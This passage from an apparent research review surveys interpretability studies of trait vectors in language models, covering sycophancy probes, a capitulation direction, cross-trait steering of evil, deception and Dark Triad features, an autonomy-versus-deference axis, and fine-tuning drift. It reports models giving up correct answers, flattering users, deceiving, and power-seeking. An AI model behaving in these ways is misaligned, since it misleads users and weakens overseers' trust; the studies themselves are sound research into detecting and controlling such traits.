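| Cosine between the factual and opinion vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Detecting factual sycophancy, factual probe (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Detecting factual sycophancy, opinion probe (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy, opinion probe (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy, factual probe (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
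| Change in factual sycophancy, factual vector (points) | 68 | 22 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, opinion vector (points) | 64 | 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, opinion vector (points) | 80 | 59 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, factual vector (points) | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two vectors were nearly interchangeable for steering, but in Llama, each subtype responded at least twice as strongly to its own vector as to the other. This partial separation resembles Pandey's nearly orthogonal directions for opinions and factual errors.

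Some of the overlap between Gemma's factual and opinion sycophancy vectors may come from its wording. A simple classifier that used only the words of the replies detected the two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, almost as well as the probes. In Llama it scored 0.88 and 0.84. When Gemma gives in, it tends to use phrases such as "You're right to push back", whatever the subject, so both vectors may contain a direction for apologising. The steering results do not rule this out, because a vector that makes Gemma apologise and concede the point would also lead the judge to label more replies as sycophantic.

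In Llama, using a separate vector for each subtype reduced sycophancy more than using one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates the researchers could reach without spoiling the replies were 11 per cent for factual sycophancy and 14 per cent for opinion sycophancy. Applying the two vectors at separately chosen strengths lowered these to 9 and 7 per cent. Some improvement was likely anyway, since the second method has an extra setting to tune.

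Even with a cosine of 0.84 between them, Gemma's factual and opinion vectors may relate differently to a third trait. If an evil vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the factual vector, its cosine with the opinion vector could mathematically be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.77.

### Motives and personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, sort sycophancy by the apparent reason for agreeing. They define three modes:

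- *Passive affiliative*: agreeing out of warmth and a wish for harmony.
- *Strategic ingratiation*: agreeing and flattering to win approval or some advantage.
- *Defensive conflict-avoidant*: agreeing for fear of a hostile reaction.

The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to play three sycophantic characters, or modes (affiliative, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant), and a fourth character who was honest and balanced. The model responded as each character to the same 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. The researchers subtracted the honest character's activation in each situation from those of the other three and averaged the differences for each mode. At layer 18, the cosine similarity was 0.87 between the affiliative and conflict-avoidant modes, 0.75 between affiliative and ingratiating, and 0.63 between ingratiating and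 conflict-avoidant. The directions common to all three modes accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in the differences.

These cosines are far higher than the ones Vennemeyer and colleagues report, partly because Jain and colleagues subtracted the same baseline from every mode, which raises the cosines, while Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the average of all other replies, which lowers them. The same activations can therefore suggest one broad sycophancy direction or several separate ones, depending on which baseline is used.

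A linear classifier identified the mode from the activations every time, but a language-model judge reading the replies chose the right character out of five only 58 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a prompt containing the character description, so the classifier only had to distinguish a few fixed descriptions.

Jain and colleagues also wrote 80 situations without character descriptions, and a new classifier told the three modes apart with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. But it may have recognised the situation rather than the mode, because the situations for the first mode featured a vulnerable person, those for the second a chance of reward and those for the third a hostile person. The directions for the modes in these situations had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 with those from the characters. A classifier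 trained on the characters scored 58 per cent on the new situations at layer 18 and 82 per cent at layer 22 (chance is 33 per cent), but only after a correction for the overall shift that the descriptions cause. These results are modest evidence that the modes exist outside role-play.

Of the three characters, only the ingratiating one is designed with a facet of extraversion, liveliness. This may help explain why the sycophancy vector in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* was closest to extraversion in small models. If most of the 200 example pairs used to build that vector contrasted eager flattery with a neutral tone, the link to extraversion could hold for ingratiation but not for anxious agreement. The result is preliminary because the paper reports its cosines only in charts and includes no steering experiments.

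The link to honesty-humility is harder to explain. In the HEXACO model, people who score low on that trait flatter others to get what they want, so a vector for flattery should point away from it. The paper attributes the link to modesty, which fits deference better than flattery. It also proposes, but does not test, several routes to sycophancy. One combines high social self-esteem and patience with low modesty, and another combines flexibility and sentimentality with a lack of curiosity. If both exist, sycophancy would be negatively related to modesty in the first and might be unrelated to it in the second.

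### The search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied the narrower behaviour of dropping a correct answer when the user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected by expressing doubt, claiming to be an expert, appealing to emotion or saying that everyone else disagreed. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42 and 43 per cent of cases.

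The researchers looked for a direction that would predict this from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its second answer. A first attempt seemed to work. With 52 examples from 13 questions, a difference of means separated giving way from holding firm in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.81. But the researchers had tested the direction on the same examples that produced it. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a difference of means from so few examples will partly fit their quirks, even if the labels are meaningless. They therefore used a stricter procedure:

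1. Build the direction from questions on which the model gave way to some objections and resisted others. This prevents it from simply separating hard questions from easy ones.
2. Leave out one question at a time, compute the direction from the rest, and score the examples from the missing question.
3. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the analysis, to see what scores arise by chance.
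4. Run the same analysis on a difference known to exist, namely whether the prompt contains an objection at all.
5. Accept the direction only if its AUROC reaches 0.70, a bar set in advance, and exceeds the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations.

With the full sample, the best AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen, barely above the chance threshold of 0.57. In Llama it was 0.55, below the threshold of 0.58. The known difference had an AUROC of 1.00 in both models.

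That last check is easy to pass, because prompts with and without an objection contain visibly different text. Passing it shows that the code works, but not that the method could find a subtle direction. The shuffled labels are more informative. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have stood out from chance, so the method should have found any direction strong enough to be useful. The result applies only to a single linear direction, read before the reply, in models of this size.

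The same researchers found such a direction in larger models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which tested eight models from the same two families with more questions and five wordings of each type of objection. The direction failed in every model with 3 billion parameters or fewer but passed in Qwen2.5-7B (0.78), Qwen2.5-14B (0.72) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.71).

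Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced switches to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of the total. Removing it from Llama-3.1-8B had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction has a causal effect only when it predicts well, but the evidence for this is thin. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the direction, which predicted poorly there, reduced switches by 2.1 points, and the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 5.9, so the effect could be as large as in Qwen2.5-7B.

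*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result in models nearly as small. It also studies correct answers that models abandon after an objection. A probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B identified these cases with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Steering the residual stream along the probe's direction had little effect, but steering selected attention heads reduced the rate of switching from 41 to 34 per cent in Gemma and from 52 to 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering the heads along random directions gave rates of 45 per cent in Gemma and 43 per cent in Llama, so some of Llama's improvement was not specific to sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil searched every head in their eight models and found no stronger signal than the residual stream would suggest, but they say that differences in design prevent a direct comparison.

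Differences in when the studies measured activations probably explain much of their disagreement. The data examples from Genadi and colleagues include the model's second answer, which often begins with an apology in sycophantic cases. Vennemeyer and colleagues and the study of factual and opinion sycophancy also use activations from the end of the reply. By then the model has already given in, so a probe only has to detect that it did. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict this in advance. Buchan did predict agreement before the reply, with an AUROC of 0.81 on new topics, but a probe could do this partly by distinguishing statements that Llama usually accepts from those it usually rejects.

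The steering results could hold even if the steering direction didn't predict capitulation. The role vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, for example, reduce sycophancy although researchers extracted them for other purposes. A sycophancy vector may therefore work well for changing a small model's behaviour but barely help predict when the model will capitulate.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work, using the same attention heads. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer, so this form of sycophancy seems only weakly related to factual accuracy. The sycophantic agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied is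 false by definition and could overlap with falsehood much more.

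## What happens to other traits when one is steered

Researchers can compare traits through behaviour by steering a model along the vector for one trait and measuring what happens to the others. The results often differ from those of cosines and probes, which compare traits through the model's activations. Some vectors that are nearly at right angles change behaviour in the same way, and some that overlap heavily have different effects.

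### The cross-trait test

The full test steers a model along each trait vector in turn and scores every trait each time. This gives a matrix with a row for each vector and a column for each trait score. Entries on the diagonal are on-target effects, such as the rise in evil from steering towards evil, and the rest are off-target effects. The matrix need not be symmetrical, because steering towards evil could raise deception even if steering towards deception did not raise evil.

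Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, summarises each row with a specificity ratio:

specificity ratio = |on-target effect| / |largest off-target effect|

Each effect is a Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the scores' standard deviation, so all the traits are on one scale. A ratio of 3 means the vector changes its own trait at least three times as much as any other trait in the matrix. A ratio below 1 means some other trait changes more. The ratio depends on the choice of other traits, since including a near-synonym of the target lowers it. It is also calculated without the sign of each effect, so it cannot show whether two traits rise together.

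There does not appear to be a published matrix showing how steering evil, sycophancy, hallucination or deception affects the other three. Such tests are rare. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks and found only two that checked properties closely related to the target. The nearest substitutes are a benchmark that steers against hallucination and an experiment on antisocial traits.

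### Steering against hallucination

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less, show less bias or stop refusing harmful requests, then measured the effects using 18 datasets. These cover sycophancy, commonsense morality and "sneaking", in which a model subtly alters an opinion it was asked to rephrase. The benchmark has no vector for evil or deception.

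Entanglement, the measure of side effects, is the root mean square of the changes in all scores outside the target. Side effects were largest for morality, political views and a group of social behaviours that includes sycophancy. They exceeded 10 percentage points in Llama and were about 5 in the other two models, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2. Because the measure squares each change, these averages don't show whether sycophancy rose or fell.

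The researchers report the direction of the effect for some pairs of traits. Stopping a model from refusing harmful requests made it significantly more sycophantic. This could mean that willingness to help with harm and willingness to agree share a component of general compliance. It is less clear that this component involves morality, because the same intervention severely lowered morality scores in Llama but hardly changed them in Qwen.

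Hallucination has no consistent relation to the other traits. Steering that reduced it usually had few side effects. In Llama, however, one method made the model contradict its source text less often but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and less moral. If a single "bad behaviour" direction controlled all these traits, the others should have improved along with hallucination.

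Steering one trait can increase or decrease another, depending on the method used to derive the vector. Two methods each improved Llama's accuracy by about 50 per cent on questions that tend to elicit invented facts, but one also reduced contradictions of the source text while the other increased them. An off-target effect is therefore a property of the particular vector, not of the trait it is named after. It also depends on how strongly the model is steered. When Siu and colleagues removed a filter that excluded interventions with large effects on ordinary text, entanglement often more than doubled.

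### Antisocial traits and deception

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, come closest to testing whether steering towards evil also raises deception. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the "Dark Triad", psychologists' term for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They did this by amplifying three sparse autoencoder features instead of using trait vectors. The features were automatically labelled as manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

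The model's average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a 12-item test of behaviour in everyday situations, scored from 1 to 5. Willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2.0 to 4.0, and willingness to retaliate for a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The two items on deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1.0. There was also no change in a second test, in which the model could mislead a trusting partner about a payoff. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model.

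The second test adds little. Its results stayed the same even when a prompt told the model to be Machiavellian, so it is unlikely to detect an effect of steering. The two deception items in the first test are more sensitive. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the average over all 12 items was 4.83, and it could not have exceeded 4.33 if those two had stayed at 1.0.

The categories also overlap. An item about letting a useful misunderstanding persist rose from 2.0 to 3.6. The researchers count it as exploitation, although it involves misleading someone. An item about claiming credit for a team's work, which they count as grandiosity, also rose. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, the steered model came to accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Some forms of dishonesty evidently increased, so the experiment is weak evidence that evil and deception are separable.

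The three features had partly different effects when amplified one at a time. The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while the feature for acting without consequences increased both aggression and callousness. The combined increase was 0.77, less than the 0.85 total of the separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). This contradicts Berg and Lulla's description of the combined effect as greater than the sum of its parts.

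### Five vectors and one effect

Yap's study has a complete matrix, though for five traits that matter when a model works as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (tolerance of novelty and uncertainty) and deference to the user. The study used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

For each trait, Yap gave the model pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged it and broke the resulting activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Yap then trained a linear probe on those features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream. The model attempted 50 tasks without steering and under 35 steering conditions. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of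 its tool calls were questions to the user.

The matrix gives the effect of each vector at strength 2, in standard deviations. Yap computed the scores from the model's actions. Autonomy means never asking the user, and deference means asking at least once. Tool use is the number of tool calls other than questions to the user, persistence is the number of turns, and risk is the share of tool calls that run code or write files. The last column follows from the other five.

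| Vector | Tool use | Autonomy | Deference | Risk | Persistence | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Autonomy | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Deference | 0.75 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Risk calibration | 0.26 | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.40 | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| Persistence | 0.25 | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.47 | −0.52 | 0.40 |

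Every vector made the model more autonomous and less deferential, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The deference and persistence vectors each reduced their own trait. Yet no two of the five vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086. The persistence and risk calibration vectors had almost identical effects, although their cosine similarity was below 0.06. Yap concludes that the model's behaviour has a dominant "agency axis", running from deferring to acting, and that several unrelated directions can move the model along it.

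The vectors did have different effects on how the model acted once it stopped asking. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of its tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88 per cent were web searches. Adding the autonomy vector while the model read the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model wrote its reply did not. Yap infers that the model's choice between asking and acting is settled before it starts writing, which would help explain why different vectors have the same main effect.

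### How near-orthogonal vectors can have the same effect

Suppose g is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises some behaviour score fastest, scaled so that its length is the rate of increase. Steering with strength α along v then changes the score by approximately

α (g·v)

This formula depends on each trait vector's overlap with g, not on the cosine between trait vectors. Five vectors of length 1 can be at right angles to one another while each has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g, in which case all five would raise the score equally. The only constraint is that the squares of their cosines with g cannot add up to more than 1.

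Even if an evil vector and a sycophancy vector have a near-zero cosine, steering towards one trait could still raise the other, because each vector could contain a different part of whatever makes a model deceive or comply.

Yap's study is an imperfect demonstration because its five vectors come from four different layers, and cosines between layers are hard to interpret. Only the vectors for tool use and risk calibration share a layer. Their cosine was −0.065, yet both raised autonomy, by 0.68 and 1.29. This pair is enough to show that nearly orthogonal vectors can raise the same trait. It also shows that predicting a trait well does not guarantee control over it, since the probes for the two traits were almost equally accurate but only the tool-use vector clearly increased its own trait.

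The scores are a more serious problem. Autonomy and deference are defined as mirror images, so the vectors for those traits could not have had a ratio above 1. All five ratios stay below 1 when the duplicate column is left out, but 0.94 and 0.91 are too close to 1 to be conclusive with 50 tasks. A model that stops using tools also counts as fully autonomous, because it never asks the user. Yap reports that the persistence and risk-calibration vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, so their large effects on "autonomy" may be signs that steering disrupted the model.

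None of the 35 steering conditions used a random vector. Strong steering in any direction might make the model stop asking the user, which would produce much the same matrix. The differences in tool choice suggest that the vectors carry some specific information, but they don't show that the shared effect is specific.

### Overlapping vectors with different effects

The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" in *PERSONA* show the reverse pattern. Their cosine similarity is 0.60, which the paper attributes to text in which anxious people are also inattentive. At the strongest setting, the nervous vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, but carelessness changed only 18 per cent as much, which would be about 15 points.

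If effects were proportional to cosines, carelessness would have changed by about 60 per cent as much. The model could have become much more careless, since its unsteered score was 2.8 and the careless vector raised it to 96.2. The two vectors must overlap mostly in components that have little effect on carelessness, perhaps ones for the style or setting of the text.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* reports a similar case in Gemma 2 27B, where the vector for a judge had a cosine of 0.65 with the vector for a peacekeeper and was closer to it than to those for a sceptic or a devil's advocate. At the same strength, the judge vector cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.3 percentage points, while the peacekeeper vector raised it by 1.8 points, which was not a significant change.

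### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

The same experiment provides the clearest example in which dissimilar vectors have similar effects on one of the four main traits. The researchers took vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the library Lu and colleagues built for the Assistant Axis. They compared these with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test presented a user's philosophical opinion and two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user. The main measure was the log ratio of the probabilities the model gave the two answers.

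The role vectors had cosines below 0.17 with the purpose-built vector, yet averaged over the three roles they achieved 68 per cent of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98 per cent in Qwen 3 32B. If effects were proportional to overlap, they could have achieved at most 17 per cent. In Gemma, the small overlap was either zero or slightly in the wrong direction, towards sycophancy. Unless the model responds very unevenly to small changes, the reduction in sycophancy must have come mainly from other components of the role vectors.

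The result is more convincing for Gemma than for Qwen. In Gemma, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector of the same size. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by an average of 0.76 on the log scale, compared with 1.97 for the purpose-built vector. The role vectors reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that random average, and the purpose-built vector did no better against its own random controls. Much of the agreement between vectors in Qwen could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to disturbance.

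Changes in probability also don't always change the answer. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on the log ratio, but it lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector and 18.1 for the sceptic vector.

A role's meaning did not reliably predict its effect on sycophancy. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase it. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from those roles to reduce it.

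A vector that reduces agreement might simply make a model contradict everyone. In a small but useful test of this off-target effect, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered towards the sceptic or the judge, as it did without steering. Three of its answers were unclear when it was steered towards the devil's advocate.

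### Why a behaviour does not determine a vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Their proof concerns small changes, for which the model's output responds approximately in proportion to the push:

1. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Steering along v with strength α changes the logits by αJv.
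2. Suppose there is a direction n that has no effect on the logits, so that Jn = 0.
3. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, and steering along v + n has the same effect as steering along v.
4. The same holds for v plus any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors with different directions produce the same output.

The proof requires at least one direction that has no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many, because activations in Llama-3.1-8B effectively occupied only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and lack of effect. The matrix J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have one for another.

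The paper then compared two methods of computing vectors for five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One method subtracted average activations, and the other took the main direction of variation. The two vectors for a trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with each produced trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Similar scores would also result if neither vector changed the trait much, and the paper doesn't report how far each one moved the model from its unsteered score in this comparison.

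A further test suggests that most of the extra directions do affect the model's output. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards formality moved the logits by 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118. The added vectors therefore changed the output about as much as the steering did, even where they hardly affected the score for the target trait. Two vectors that steer one trait equally well may have quite different effects on others.

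Because part of a trait vector may have no effect on behaviour, the cosine between two vectors is a less reliable guide to whether their effects are similar. Suppose each vector consists of an effective part of length 1 and an inert part of length 2 at right angles to it. If two vectors have the same effective part but unrelated inert parts, their effects are identical, yet their cosine is only 1/5, or 0.2. If they have the same inert part but orthogonal effective parts, their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, although they push the output in unrelated directions.

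Cosines still describe how a model's activations differ between two kinds of text, which is what matters for a monitor that uses projections. Comparing Jv for the two traits would better predict the effects of steering, because it removes the parts of each vector that have no effect on the output. Researchers would have to average this comparison over many prompts, and it would hold only for weak steering.

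### Steering along two vectors at once

Zeng and colleagues tested combinations in their study of 53 traits. They took the 19 traits that were not specific to a setting such as therapy or teaching, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and steered Qwen3-8B along each of the 171 possible pairs. Both vectors were at the highest strength in the study. They then compared each trait's score with the score that its vector had achieved alone and sorted the outcomes into three groups:

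- *Constructive*: both traits score at least 50 out of 100, and neither falls more than 20 points.
- *Dominant*: one trait scores at least 50 while the other falls more than 20 points.
- *Destructive*: both fall more than 20 points.

| Outcome | Pairs | Mean cosine between the vectors | Mean of the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 | 106 |
| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 | 85 |
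| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 | 56 |

The destructive pairs included evil and sycophancy, evil and sarcasm, and evil and anger. The vectors in destructive pairs were more similar on average than those in the other groups, so a high cosine similarity did not indicate that two traits would combine well.

All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two traits that the model rarely shows without steering. When at least one trait was one the model shows by default, such as conscientiousness, the worst outcome was that the other trait faded. Zeng and colleagues call these default traits anchors. This pattern is partly expected, because a trait that the model shows anyway doesn't need its vector to score highly.

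The combination of evil and sycophancy may have collapsed because two full-strength vectors push the model too far for it to write a coherent reply in either character. This explanation is likelier than incompatibility between malice and eagerness to please, because anger and evil go together easily in fiction and that pair collapsed too. Similar vectors would make the problem worse, because two vectors of equal length with cosine c have a sum √(2 + 2c) times as long as either, which is 1.57 for a cosine of 0.24 and 1.40 for a cosine of −0.02. Combining the evil vector with a random one of the same length would test this explanation, but the study has no random-vector controls.

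The pair test showed that the model did not express evil and sycophancy strongly together, but not whether steering towards evil alone raises or lowers sycophancy. The single-vector runs could have shown this if the judge had scored every reply for all 19 traits.

### An evil vector from a different model

The second model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the positive examples for evil, so the standard method produced no vector. Zeng and colleagues instead used a public variant of the model, fine-tuned to prioritise completing a task over honesty, consent and authorisation. Its replies to the evil prompts averaged 56 out of 100 for evil, compared with 4 for the opposite prompts, which was enough to compute a vector.

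Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 62. The standard deviation was 44, so the replies probably included many that were strongly evil and many that were not evil at all. Some of the replies that were not evil were refusals that began in the model's written reasoning, which flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course. The original model therefore had a usable direction for evil, even though it had refused to write the examples.

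This vector may combine evil with other traits more than usual. The variant's training made it less honest and more compliant in general, and a vector from its replies could include both tendencies. The researchers scored the steered model only for evil, so they could not tell whether deception and sycophancy also rose.

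## Whether projections predict joint changes after fine-tuning

Steering affects a model only while researchers add the vector, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist. One way to predict unwanted effects is to measure how far training has moved the model along each trait vector. How well these measurements predict joint changes, such as a rise in both evil and deception, depends on which of three claims holds.

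### Three claims

Let Δp_A be the change in a model's projection on the vector for trait A after fine-tuning, and Δs_A the change in the judge's score for that trait.

1. Δp_A predicts Δs_A. Movement along the evil vector predicts more evil.
2. Δp_A predicts Δs_B. Movement along the evil vector predicts more deception.
3. All the projections together predict the whole profile of score changes.

If the relations are linear, the third claim is

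Δs = M Δp

where each entry of the matrix M gives the change in one trait's score per unit of movement along one vector. Suppose only the diagonal entries of M differ from zero. Each vector then predicts its own trait and nothing else, yet the profile forecast still works, because it is just a set of separate forecasts. An accurate profile therefore does not show that the traits are linked. That depends on the off-diagonal entries.

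### Predicting a trait from its own vector

Later papers, including *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), report that the 2025 persona-vector work found a strong correlation between the shift along a vector and the model's later expression of the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* adds that the 2025 work proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

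*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* provides evidence that projections predict changes in evil expression after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars, written in the voice of an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. In Qwen2.5-14B, training examples that moved activations further along the evil vector led to stronger evil expression. But the comparison combined evil answers with merely incorrect advice, which moved the model much less, so part of the relation may reflect the difference between the two datasets.

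These fine-tunes could also have tested the second claim, but the projection analysis covers only evil. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to adopt one of the three characters when a trigger phrase appeared. They report that the other traits stayed low when the trigger was present, but give no scores in the text. If so, a model can learn one of these characters without the other two, at least when the training data also includes normal answers to the same questions.

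Some vectors measure their own traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* compared projections with the trait level specified in the system prompt, on a five-point scale. The level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the projections for traits such as toxicity and empathy, but about 56 per cent for sycophancy and 34 per cent for hallucination. These figures limit how strongly two projections can correlate. If sycophancy and hallucination always rose by the same amount, and the errors in the two projections were unrelated, the projections would correlate at only √0.56 × √0.34, or 0.44.

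### What a test of the other two claims needs

Testing the second claim requires many fine-tuned models, with a projection and a behavioural score for every trait in each. Simple correlations are not enough. Suppose that, across the models, the evil projection correlates at 0.8 with the deception projection, and the deception projection correlates at 0.9 with deceptive behaviour. The evil projection could then correlate at 0.72 with deceptive behaviour without improving predictions made from the deception projection alone.

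A partial correlation removes this overlap. For x (the evil projection), y (the deception score) and z (the deception projection), it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9, which is zero. A correlation of 0.72 is useful for monitoring whatever its source, so the distinction may not matter there. It does matter when asking whether the evil vector itself carries information about deception.

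Even a partial correlation can mislead when z is a poor measure. If the hallucination projection measures hallucination poorly, any vector that happens to correlate with it may seem to add information. The number of models also limits the analysis, since with 20 fine-tunes and one control variable, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to stand out from chance.

The test also needs several controls. Fine-tuning on neutral data shows which projections rise after any training, and random vectors show how much the projection onto an arbitrary direction can move. Researchers need to repeat runs with different random seeds to separate the effect of the data from chance. They also need to score the training data for every trait, because an "evil" dataset full of lies would raise deception directly.

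### Side effects of training on one trait

No published study appears to meet all these requirements for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) come closest on the behavioural side in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models (Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) on 50 example replies showing one trait, scored the results on 24 traits, and repeated this for each trait. They also induced the traits with system prompts, with examples in the prompt, and with reinforcement learning that used the judge's score as the reward.

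To keep the traits apart, the researchers scored every example reply on every other trait and replaced questions that mixed traits. The other traits still changed, on average about a quarter as much as the target trait across all methods. The LessWrong post *persona cartography charting language model personality* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which ten fine-tunes for personality traits each shifted their target trait most but were not completely independent.

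Hunter and colleagues then used factor analysis to find traits that rise and fall together, and found the same three factors in all three models. A trait's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

| Factor | Traits with notable loadings |
|---|---|
| First | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| Second | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44) |
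| Third | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

The battery has no trait called evil, hallucination or deception. Spitefulness and punitiveness are the closest to evil. They belong mainly to a different factor from sycophancy, and honesty belongs to a third factor. Sycophancy's link with narcissism fits the crosscoder study, where the feature closest to the sycophancy vector also concerned narcissistic personalities.

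The factors are separate partly because the method forces them to be uncorrelated. The analysis also pools prompted and trained models. When the researchers used only the models fine-tuned to increase a trait (14 to 18 per base model), the data supported only one or two factors.

Many effects ran in one direction only. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training for narcissism barely changed honesty and humility (−0.08). Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. Across all pairs, the effect of training for trait A on trait B had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with a forecast based on the effect of B on A. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, this correlation was 0.56.

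Cosine similarity is symmetric, so cosines between trait vectors could not by themselves predict this asymmetry. Part of it may come from changes that follow almost any fine-tuning. If every run makes a model care less about the user, training on spitefulness will appear to reduce care, but training on care need not reduce spitefulness. Subtracting each trait's average change across runs before comparing the two effects would show how much asymmetry remains.

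### How much any fine-tuning changes

Hunter and colleagues call this general change "drift" and measured it in two ways. The first was the average change in a trait across all the fine-tunes aimed at other traits. The second was the change after training on neutral replies, which weren't meant to elicit any particular trait. By the first measure, Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user fell by 0.99 and its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56. By the second, care fell by 0.34 and compliance rose by 0.15.

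The drift correlated strongly (0.88) with the difference between the chat model and its base version. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. Several bad traits can therefore worsen at once, even when the training data contains none of them.

Drift turned out to be one of the better forecasts of side effects. The table compares it with others.

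| Forecast for the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of the other fine-tunes (drift) | 0.58 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral replies | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

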